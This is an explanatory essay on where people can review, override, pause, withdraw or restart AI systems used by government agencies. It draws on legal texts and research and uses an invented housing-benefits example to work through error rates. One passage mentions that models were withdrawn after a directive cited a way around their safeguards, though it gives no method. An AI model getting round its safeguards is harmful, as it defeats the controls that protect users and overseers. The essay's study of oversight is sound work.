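# Where humans can stop or correct government AI systems, and why those points fail

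## What an intervention point is and what it needs in order to work

An *intervention point* is a place in the life or operation of an AI system where a person can correct, pause or end what it does. Government agencies use AI systems to sort benefit claims, rank visa applications, direct police patrols and flag families for child-protection visits, and they usually promise that a person can step in when the system gets something wrong. That promise can refer to very different safeguards, from a caseworker who glances at a screen before clicking "accept" to a director who can switch the software off nationwide.

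In April 2026, Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, asked US federal agencies who has the power to stop an AI system once it is in use and starts to drift, misfire or exceed its intended role. In a Nextgov commentary, *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, he argued that agencies focus much more on whether a tool is safe or compliant enough to field than on who governs it afterwards. The piece is opinion, and Sidney doesn't count how many agencies could answer his question. But the question is a good one because an agency can only answer it by naming someone.

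### One system from approval to withdrawal

Suppose a regional agency buys software to help decide applications for housing support. (This example and its figures are invented.) The company that supplies the software is its *provider*, and the agency that uses it is the *deployer*. The software compares each applicant's declared income with payroll records, then proposes to grant, reduce or refuse the payment. It handles 10,000 decisions a month.

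The first intervention point is approval, when a senior official can accept the system for use, reject it, or confine it to simple cases. Sidney grants that this step has value but thinks it is not enough on its own. A tool may pass legal review and procurement, and someone may later suspect that staff are using it in ways that break the assumptions behind its approval.

Once the system runs, each proposal goes to a *reviewer*, the official who checks a system's outputs before or after they take effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, considers the moment before they take effect the most consequential, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). It gives the example of a welfare system that would ideally detect a conflict between income records and declared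 income, alert an official and hand the case over. The EDPS also warns agencies against counting on this, because many systems cannot reliably detect cases they can't handle.

Review gives the reviewer the chance to *override* the system, which means departing from its output in one case. Review and override are different, because a reviewer can open a file, doubt the proposed refusal and accept it anyway.

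A manager might also pause the software, for every applicant or for one group of them. This is a *stop*, which means any interruption of the system's operation, whoever orders it and however they do it. An applicant who has been refused can appeal, but she must first suspect a mistake, and by then she may have missed a month's rent. Finally, the agency can withdraw the system permanently.

| Intervention point | Who acts | What changes |
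|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Senior official | Whether and where the system runs |
| Review of a case | Reviewer | Nothing yet; an error may come to light |
| Override | Reviewer | One decision |
| Pause | Manager with the power to order it | All decisions, or all of one kind |
| Appeal | Applicant, then an official or tribunal | One decision, after it has taken effect |
| Withdrawal | Agency leadership | All future decisions |

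Review, override and appeal are forms of *case-level intervention*, in which somebody changes one decision or output while the system keeps running. Approval, pause and withdrawal are *system-level*, meaning that somebody narrows, pauses or withdraws the whole system. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) explains why people need both. A person contesting a loan or a grade wants the decision revisited and has no interest in halting the model, but halting makes sense once a model is making systematic errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), draws the same distinction with a hospital example, in which a radiologist corrects the software's report on one patient and the clinical lead suspends the software for a whole class of scans. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which scores countries' AI rules, gives its top mark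 only to rules that set out both override of decisions and deactivation of the system.

### Why "human in the loop" settles so little

Officials tend to describe any of these arrangements as having a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the phrase to remotely controlled machinery, where it described a literal loop. Information went from sensors to a controller and instructions went back to the moving parts, with an operator on that path. A benefits decision has no such return path, because the letter goes to the applicant and the software moves on to the next file.

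The everyday meaning of "in the loop" adds to the confusion. Someone kept in the loop receives information but isn't expected to act on it. An agency can therefore truthfully say "in the loop" of an official who sees every output but can't change any of them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from one *on* the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In the housing agency, these might be the reviewer, her team leader and the director. The terms describe each person's role in relation to the software, but not whether any of them could stop it in practice. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop commentary on federal practice, similarly argues that reviewers may satisfy the formal requirement while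 lacking the information, expertise, time or backing to challenge the system.

Wilson and colleagues propose that agencies replace the phrase "human in the loop" with questions about who is involved, where they sit in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect. Their argument is conceptual, and they call for surveys and workplace studies to find out what the people involved actually do. Even without those studies, the questions distinguish one arrangement from another better than the phrase does.

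### 10,000 decisions, 400 of them wrong

Suppose 400 of the housing agency's 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong. If reviewers notice 60% of the errors, or 240, and act on half of those, they correct 120 decisions and the other 280 stand.

Reviewers fail to correct some errors because they don't notice them and others because they notice but don't act, and these problems need different remedies. Better training might raise the share of errors that reviewers notice to 90%, and they would then correct 180. If they noticed no more than before but acted on everything they noticed, they would correct 240. An agency that responds to every failure with more training may be working on the smaller problem.

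Managers are reassured because the reviewers overrode 120 of 10,000 outputs, which means they agreed with the software 98.8% of the time. Nobody there knows that the true error rate is 4%.

Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can also introduce errors. Because correct decisions so outnumber wrong ones, even a low rate of mistaken changes matters. If the reviewers mistakenly change one in eighty of the 9,600 correct decisions, they create 120 new errors, enough to cancel everything they achieved. This counts all errors alike, which is crude, since a wrongful refusal usually hurts an applicant more than a wrongful grant.

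Now suppose that all 400 errors happen because the software reads a one-off payment of back wages as regular monthly income. A single system-level stop, pausing the software for applicants with back pay, would address the cause of all 400, including the 160 that no reviewer noticed, but it would only prevent errors from that day on. As Perez stresses, halting a system does not undo what it has already done, so someone would still have to reopen the earlier refusals.

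If the 400 errors instead have unrelated causes, such as a smudged scan or a mistyped figure, careful review of individual files is the better tool, because a full stop would delay 9,600 sound decisions to catch 400 bad ones. Reviewers who see one file at a time are badly placed to tell whether errors share a cause, since that depends on a pattern across files. This is why Gaube and colleagues separate a real-time layer of oversight, where people correct single outputs, from a systemic layer, where people watch aggregate behaviour and can redesign or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same oddity should be able to report it to people who can address the cause.

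The EDPS offers two standards for judging whether human oversight works. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing or mitigating harm. With 120 corrections and few mistaken overrides, the housing agency's review meets both standards, yet 280 households still receive the wrong decision every month. Because neither definition sets a minimum, the standards are useful for identifying a purely symbolic reviewer but much less useful for deciding how much correction is enough.

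### What a working point needs

Much of the recent thinking on conditions for oversight draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and conclude that a person needs four things to do this: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adopts a version of these conditions, and Gaube and colleagues build on them to define two preconditions for intervening. The first, "oversight capability", includes the person's authority, skills, willingness, awareness of the situation, and coordination with others. The second, "intervention feasibility", is whether an action is available, addresses the risk, and is worth its effort, cost and side effects.

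Perez comes at the matter from the stop itself and divides it into four dimensions:

- *technical affordances*: what can be stopped, where, how quickly and with what collateral harm
- *interruption authority*: who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection
- *epistemic triggers*: what evidence is enough to justify stopping
- *epistemic standing*: whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop

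Together these yield seven conditions.

| Condition | Perez | Gaube and colleagues | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical means | Technical affordances | Intervention feasibility | Means to intervene and override |
| Authority | Interruption authority | Part of oversight capability | Agency to override |
| Trigger | Epistemic triggers | Guidelines on when to intervene | No separate condition |
| Knowledge to judge | Epistemic standing (whose knowledge counts) | Relevant cues that people can see, notice and interpret | Access to relevant information |
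| Time | Speed, within technical affordances | Part of feasibility | Separate advice on review time |
| Willingness to act | No separate dimension | Part of oversight capability | Fitting intentions |
| Restart conditions | Raised alongside the four dimensions | Not among the preconditions | Not among the conditions |

The overlap means less than it seems to, because Perez also cites Sterz and colleagues as a source for his scheme. Nobody derived these lists by measuring which agencies prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on their framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that it clarified who was responsible for what. This suggests the template is usable, but doesn't show whether oversight designed with it stops more errors. The seven conditions are best read as a checklist of ways to fail, any of which could happen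 at the housing agency.

An intervention point first needs the technical means to intervene. The reviewer needs a working way to change a decision, and the manager needs a way to switch the software off for some or all applicants. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. An override that the payment system overwrites at midnight would be another. The agency also needs a fallback for handling applications. If it pauses the software and has no staff to decide them by hand, 10,000 people wait. A *fail-safe*, an arrangement that brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, might here continue existing payments at the old rate until officials catch up.

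The means to stop a system and the authority to stop it can easily belong to different people. A technician may be able to shut down the server without having the right to, while the director who has that right depends on the provider to do it. *Authority to stop* is the recognised power to order a stop without first getting someone else's consent. Sidney wants it held by someone who does not first have to get through "an internal maze of legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews". Naming someone on an organisation chart is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a manager whom the organisation calls responsible but who can neither understand the system nor change it.

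The person with authority also needs a *trigger*, which is the evidence or threshold that justifies or requires an intervention. The housing agency might decide in advance that 20 overrides in a week for the same reason will pause the software for that type of case. With 120 overrides a month, all from the back-pay fault, it would reach the threshold in the first week. This works only if reviewers record their reasons in a form that somebody can count. Without a threshold, whoever reports the problem has to make the whole case for intervening to colleagues who have a chart showing 98.8% agreement.

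Knowing about an error requires both detecting it and believing the people who report it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of detecting signals. The relevant cue has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If a back payment appears in the file as an ordinary wage, even an alert reviewer has nothing to notice. Perez's idea of standing adds the question of who is believed. The applicant knows that the money came only once. If the agency treats her appeal only as a complaint to resolve, and not as evidence about the software, the people who know most about the fault have no influence on whether the system is stopped.

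Time is the easiest condition to check and perhaps the easiest to neglect. Three full-time reviewers, each working 150 hours a month, would have 2.7 minutes per file. That may be enough to confirm that a payslip matches a figure on a form, but it is far too little to judge whether someone's circumstances amount to hardship. The EDPS similarly says that checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Time also matters at the system level, because the software produces about 90 more wrong decisions every week between the first suspicion and the pause.

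Reviewers must also be willing to override the system. Those in the example noticed 240 errors and let 120 of them go, for reasons that may have little to do with the software. According to the EDPS, people hesitate to override because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when it is wrong, also makes errors harder to notice in the first place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore includes the design principle that overriding the system must not harm staff members' careers, even where the agency measures them by how many cases they close.

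People may fail to use a stop even when almost every other condition holds. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The hazard was obvious, a marked stop button was beside them, and anyone was allowed to press it. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody pressed the button until a transit employee arrived. It is hard to tell from outside whether the riders lacked the will to press it or never thought of it. An assessment based only on means, authority, evidence and expertise would have rated that escalator safe.

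Perez disagrees with much of the oversight literature. He argues that if the human is the weakest link, the law should not assume that every stop requires a person, and that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and then calls a person. The housing agency could do this by having the software pause automatically when overrides reach the threshold of 20, so that an official's hesitation could not delay the pause. The system would still depend on people, because reviewers must be willing to make the overrides that are counted, and an official must choose the threshold and decide what happens after the pause.

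*Restart conditions* set out what must be shown before a stopped system may run again. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that settles who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. He does describe one restart tied to evidence. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models after a US government directive that cited a way around their safeguards. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after it had trained a filter that blocked the method. For the housing agency, the conditions might be that the provider reruns last month's back-pay cases correctly, staff reopen the old refusals, and a named official signs off. Without some such conditions, the agency will come under pressure to restart early as undecided applications pile up. A manager who foresees that backlog and cannot say what would end the pause may well decide not to order one.

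## What laws and government policies require

The main laws and policies on how public bodies use AI contain a good deal about reviewing decisions, less about halting a system, and almost nothing about restarting one. The housing manager would not find her restart conditions there.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that helps decide who receives public benefits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without human involvement. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum safeguards for *high-impact AI*, the federal category for AI uses with serious effects on rights or safety. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to its federal agencies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)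 publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, whose item MANAGE 2.4 concerns switching systems off. The table uses the 2024 text of the AI Act, M-25-21 as issued, and the Canadian Directive as it stood in 2021.

| Text | Who may intervene | By what means | On what trigger | How the system may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Person assigned to oversight | Override of an output; stop button or similar | That person's judgement | No provision |
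| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Suspending its own use; informing the provider and the authority | Reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk | No provision |
| AI Act, Articles 79 to 83 | National market surveillance authority | Ordering correction, withdrawal or recall | A finding of risk or non-compliance | Once corrected, by implication |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Affected person, then an official | Human reconsideration of one decision | A solely automated decision with serious effects | The system never stops |
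| M-25-21 | The agency | Human oversight, fail-safe, appeal, discontinuation | For discontinuation, failure to meet the minimum practices | Compliance or a waiver, by implication |
| Canada's Directive | Official who takes the final decision | Intervention points during the process | High or very high impact of the decision | The system never stops |
| NIST, MANAGE 2.4 | Whoever the organisation makes responsible | Superseding, disengaging or deactivating the system | Results inconsistent with the intended use | No provision |

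### The EU AI Act

Article 14(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its outputs, and disregard or reverse them. The person must also be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These duties require the provider only to make oversight possible. The provider of the housing software could meet them with a working override and stop button, and the reviewers could still miss 160 errors a month because back pay looks like wages.

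Neither the Act nor any other instrument that Perez examined defines a safe state. The definition matters to the housing agency because freezing all payments and continuing them at the old rate would both count as halting the software, and tenants would notice the difference within a month. The provider has to describe its oversight measures in the technical documentation and the instructions for use, but it writes both before the agency has handled any cases.

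Article 26(5) places the duty to suspend on the deployer. An agency that has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when staff use it according to the instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the supervising authority. Perez calls this trigger "self-judging" because the deployer also decides whether the threshold has been reached. He classes deployers as private actors, which poorly fits a public body such as a housing agency. But the agency is in much the same position as a bank, because it would have to conclude that software it chose, paid for and needs to clear 10,000 files a month may present a risk.

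Read literally, the trigger for suspending use also has a gap. Suppose the instructions require staff to check one-off payments by hand, and staff gradually stop doing so. The agency is then breaching a separate duty to follow the instructions, but Article 26(5) does not require it to suspend use, because the risk doesn't come from following the instructions. Arthur Sidney worried about a similar drift in use in his Nextgov commentary.

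Articles 79 to 83 provide for outside enforcement by each EU country's market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale and, under the Act, AI systems. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority must restrict or remove the system itself. Article 80 extends these powers to systems that a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk, and Article 81 lets the European Commission settle disputes over national measures. Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as missing documentation.

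Authorities can use these powers on a system already in operation, because the Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system's use. But the powers are slow, and no authority may simply press the stop button that Article 14 requires. Over 15 working days, the back-pay fault would produce about 280 more wrong decisions, on top of those made during the investigation before the order.

The overseer, the deployer, the provider and the authority each hold part of the power to halt a system. Perez observes that the Act connects them only through duties to notify one another. It specifies who must be told of a problem but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

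An agency can also legally become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it. The company that built the software must then cooperate with the agency and give it reasonable technical access, but the Act intends this help for proving that the system conforms, not for stopping it. Perez points out that the duty to act can pass to the party less able to stop the system. An agency that heavily adapts a tool it bought could end up in this position without noticing.

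The applicant who knows that her back pay was a one-time payment has even less influence. She is entitled to know that a high-risk system played a part in the decision and to get an explanation of its role. If she thinks someone has broken the Act, she can complain to the market surveillance authority, which only has to take her complaint into account.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* reports that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the timetable for several of them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to stand-alone uses such as benefits, policing and migration. According to Perez, Articles 82 and 83 apply from 2 August 2026. If the postponement did not affect those articles, the authorities received powers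 over high-risk systems more than a year before agencies must appoint anyone to oversee those systems.

### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has wide exceptions, which allow full automation where a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention and contest the result. Government agencies are more likely to rely on a law, in which case the GDPR leaves it to that law to set suitable safeguards.

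Some rules cover only decisions made "solely" by automated systems. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that, read literally, this wording exempts any decision with even nominal human involvement. Agencies therefore have an incentive to add someone who clicks "accept". Green also objects that a right to human intervention after the fact puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right.

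The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, after Green had written. Its SCHUFA ruling concerned a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to enter a contract, even if a person at the lender nominally makes the final choice. The case was about private credit, but the reasoning seems to fit a supplier's risk score that caseworkers nearly always follow. Whether they do is a question of fact that nobody can answer by reading the statute or the agency's policy.

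A rule against solely automated decisions gives agencies a reason to add a token reviewer, but a rule that applies only when humans are involved can lead them to remove human review altogether. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes organisations that automate to avoid rules of the second kind. The US National Security Agency reportedly minimised human contact with the material it collected, reasoning that without a human there was no "search" under the Fourth Amendment.

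### Rules for an agency's own systems

M-25-21 is closer to what the housing manager needs because it addresses agencies as the bodies that run the systems. As issued, it required agencies with high-impact AI to arrange suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. They also had to give people harmed by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. If a use did not meet the minimum practices, the agency had to discontinue it safely. This duty applies to the system as a whole, and its trigger is more definite than "reason to think" there may be a risk.

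However, each agency decides for itself whether the trigger applies, and the memorandum also allows waivers. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing, on the ground that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency with no staff left to decide cases by hand could argue in good faith that following the practice would impede its operations. The more an agency depends on the software, the stronger this argument is and the harder the software would be to stop.

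Canada's Directive requires more human involvement in decisions with a greater likely impact. In the 2021 version, which Green quotes, decisions likely to have a high or very high impact needed "specific human intervention points", and a human had to make the final decision. This ensures that a person approves each of these decisions, but an official could comply by accepting every recommendation without reading the files.

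Organisations that follow NIST's MANAGE 2.4 have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and they make particular people responsible for doing so. Perez notes that the item requires these mechanisms to be "in place and applied", whereas company frameworks tend to require only documents. Of the triggers in the table, this one fits the back-pay fault most easily, but it is also the only one that is not binding on anyone.

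### Forty instruments and seven binding stops

To find out how common legal powers to halt AI are, Perez collected forty instruments written mainly to govern AI, from the United States, the EU, China, Korea and Vietnam, together with international texts, technical standards and company frameworks. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. In each instrument he looked for a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build the capacity to halt into the system. He also recorded whether the halt would affect a running system, a service or its use, a product's presence on the market, or a decision to develop or deploy a model.

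Seven of the forty contain a binding stop requirement. Only three of those apply to a system that is already running: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and an older Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four are two Chinese measures on AI services, Korea's newer AI statute and California's AI Transparency Act. They work by suspending a service, ordering a company to end a violation or revoking a licence. Such provisions can have little to do with the concerns of a benefits office. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels that mark content as AI-generated.

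The Korean and Vietnamese laws go further than the EU's in one respect, by letting a public authority act on its own view of the danger. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no institution exists to use it. It also wouldn't help the housing applicants, who have lost money but have not been physically hurt.

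Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more fully than any other national instrument Perez examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order a suspension themselves. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authority can also act before any incident during a transitional period if it finds that they risk causing serious harm.

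American AI laws and policies mostly require companies to report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but give nobody the power to interrupt a model. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 recommends controls and audits, but has no provision for halting anything.

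"Seven in forty" is only a rough measure of how rare stopping powers are. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a binding stop. Without them the figure is seven in twenty-seven, and without the technical standards and company frameworks it is seven in eighteen. Perez also had to make judgement calls, such as counting Korea's newer statute because an order to end a violation might force a company to stop providing its system.

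A more serious limit for government use is that the forty instruments include neither M-25-21 nor Canada's Directive. Perez concludes that no American AI-specific instrument provides an institutional answer to stopping a running system. M-25-21 is at least a partial answer because it obliges agencies to discontinue non-compliant uses, though it covers only the government's own systems. Other kinds of law can also halt AI, as when two Anthropic models were withdrawn in June 2026 under an export-control order. Perez's finding that no instrument settles who may authorise a restart is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the number of instruments reviewed and none of the provisions in the table weakens it.

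Counting provisions cannot show how agencies behave. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* states that it does not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance. An agency may pause its software at the first odd result even though no law requires it to, while another may never have used its well-drafted stop clause.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examines human review of individual cases, while Perez looks for ways to halt systems. Green defines "human oversight" as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. He collected 41 documents and sorted them by the principle each one emphasised. They included recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, official guidance, and documents on two controversial kinds of American risk-assessment tools: those used in criminal justice, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool,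 which helps child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports to investigate.

Twenty laws and bills, many of them modeled on the GDPR, restrict solely automated decisions. Fourteen documents stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". This generally means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. None of the seven defines the term precisely.

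The size of these groups partly reflects how Green searched. Ten of the fourteen documents on discretion concern the risk-assessment tools. He chose these tools because they were controversial, and their defenders had reason to emphasise human judgement. He also used the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The survey is good evidence of what policymakers were writing at the time, but not of how widespread each approach is.

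His argument against these policies runs as follows.

1. Governments justify using algorithms in serious decisions by having a person oversee them.
2. This protects people only if the overseer can recognise a bad output and replace it with a better decision.
3. Research indicates that people cannot do this reliably. They accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and neither training nor explanations of the algorithm have solved the problem.
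4. Oversight therefore does not reliably prevent the harm.
5. It nevertheless reassures lawmakers, courts and the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and it exposes frontline staff to blame when something goes wrong.
6. Oversight policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems without fixing them.

Green's argument depends mostly on the empirical claim that people cannot oversee algorithms in the way policies require. He cites an exception, an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors. If there are many such exceptions, the claim weakens to "people often fail at this, and agencies seldom check". That would still be a serious problem for the policies, because Green found none that required an agency to test how people and the algorithm worked together before using the system. His remedy therefore starts with evidence from such tests.

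Green's best example for the claim about legitimacy is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. The case concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult it at sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings about its weaknesses. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's worries about accuracy and due process remain. This is a fair criticism of how the court decided the case, but it works less well against the general idea that a judge may give a score some weight without letting it determine the sentence.

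In *Loomis*, human discretion was a condition of using the tool, so the link between oversight and legitimacy is clear. Green's other examples are less conclusive. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, then responded to criticism by calling it a "second opinion" for staff to review. This shows that the agency used oversight as a defence, but not that it would have given up the algorithm without that defence.

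Green attributes the legitimacy problem to people's failure to catch errors, but later argues that even ideal oversight would legitimise unjust systems. If reviewers corrected every mistake in a facial-recognition system, critics would find it harder to argue that police should not have it at all. Their objection is to the system itself, so evidence about reviewers' accuracy cannot settle it. Someone who thinks the housing software is a legitimate tool with a 4% error rate can accept Green's evidence about reviewers and still reject this later argument.

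### What else a person might be there to do

Green's test assumes the person is there mainly to improve decisions. Crootof and colleagues think policymakers often have other purposes but rarely state them. The table below lists the nine roles they identify, and its right-hand column adds invented examples from the housing agency.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
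| Corrective | Fix errors, fit decisions to circumstances, counter bias | Notices that the income was back pay |
| Resilience | Act as a backup, or stop the system in an emergency | Decides files by hand during a pause |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision legitimate | Explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Hears the applicant before refusing her |
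| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Signs the decision and answers for it |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof of action, or represent other people and values | Appears in the annual report as the safeguard |
| Friction | Slow automated decisions down | Holds every refusal for a day |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keeps a post that software could replace |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Helps applicants with the online form |

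The roles listed are examples, and one person may fill several at once. The list can be used against Green's argument because it shows that a reviewer can fail at one role and succeed at another. For example, an official who listens to an applicant for half an hour and then confirms a correct refusal may have done everything that dignity required, even though she corrected nothing.

This reply is a weaker defense of the policies in Green's survey than it might seem. Dignity plausibly requires some contact with the person affected, and a reviewer with 2.7 minutes per file will never speak to the applicant. If lawmakers want people to be heard, an appeal hearing is a better place for it than a check on the software's output. Officials who defend a system by pointing to its reviewers usually promise protection from mistakes, so they can't answer evidence of missed mistakes by saying the reviewers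 had another purpose.

Accountability is an even more awkward defence of human oversight, because it can amount to the problem Green criticises. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the US Navy. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after a confusing navigation system let crew members transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then installed a modified version of the system on other destroyers. Having a person to blame did not make the system safer in either case. Crootof and colleagues themselves cite Green's point that oversight can legitimise a faulty algorithm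 whatever role the person is supposed to play.

Their main advice is that lawmakers should decide what they want the person to do and then regulate the human and the machine as one system. Lawmakers need to state this purpose because it determines how to test whether adding a person has worked. For example, applicants could report whether anyone listened to them, and a drill could show whether staff can take over during a pause. If the purpose is correction, Green's test is the right one.

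Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began seizing wages and tax refunds from those who did not answer, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that found 93% of these accusations were wrong. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. But the agency had already involved people in some cases, and 44% of those accusations were wrong too. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between the error rates does not measure how much the reviewers helped. Still, an agency could fully comply with a rule requiring a human reviewer while nearly half of its accusations were false.

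## What experiments show about people who review AI outputs

Michigan's figures show that false fraud accusations got past the people involved, but not why. Experiments are better suited to explaining this, because the researcher decides which outputs are wrong and who sees them, whereas a benefits agency seldom knows which of its files contain errors.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

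Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, such as by confirming a refusal based on income even though a letter in the file explains that the income was back pay. In an *error of omission*, the reviewer fails to act on a problem because the software raised no alert.

The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

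The same reviewer can make both mistakes, accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones. If her manager urges her to be more sceptical, she may make the first mistake less often and the second more often. Whether the agency gains from this depends on how many bad and good outputs she reviews, and in a benefits office those numbers are very unequal.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

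Suppose the housing agency's reviewers now act on every error they notice, and so correct 60% of the 400 errors and leave 160. But they also wrongly overturn 10% of the 9,600 correct decisions, which creates 960 new errors. The agency ends the month with 1,120 wrong decisions, instead of the 400 it would have had without review.

Because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 24 to one, reviewers who overturn one correct decision in ten add more errors than they remove. They remove 240 errors, so review helps only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 240 of the 9,600 correct decisions, or 2.5%.

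| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | New errors | Errors left after review | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 160 | 100% |
| 1% | 96 | 256 | 71% |
| 2.5% | 240 | 400 | 50% |
| 10% | 960 | 1,120 | 20% |

The same reasoning works for any system. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only when

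*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

With *e* at 4% and *c* at 60%, the limit is 2.5%. If the supplier improves the software until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.6%, so reviewers of better software can make fewer mistakes before they exceed the limit.

The last column of the table offers a more practical test. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An agency can estimate that share without knowing the software's true error rate by having a second official re-examine a sample of overridden files.

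The calculation assumes that every decision is either right or wrong, that overturning a wrong decision makes it right, and that all errors are equally bad. The housing software can grant, reduce or refuse a payment, so a reviewer may replace one wrong outcome with another, which makes the limit stricter. Unequal harms can loosen it. If the reviewers removed only wrongful refusals and introduced only wrongful grants, and the agency considered the refusals four times as harmful, the reviewers who overturn 10% would prevent as much harm as they caused. The calculation also omits the cost of staff time and treats the two rates as independent, although a more suspicious reviewer will probably raise both.

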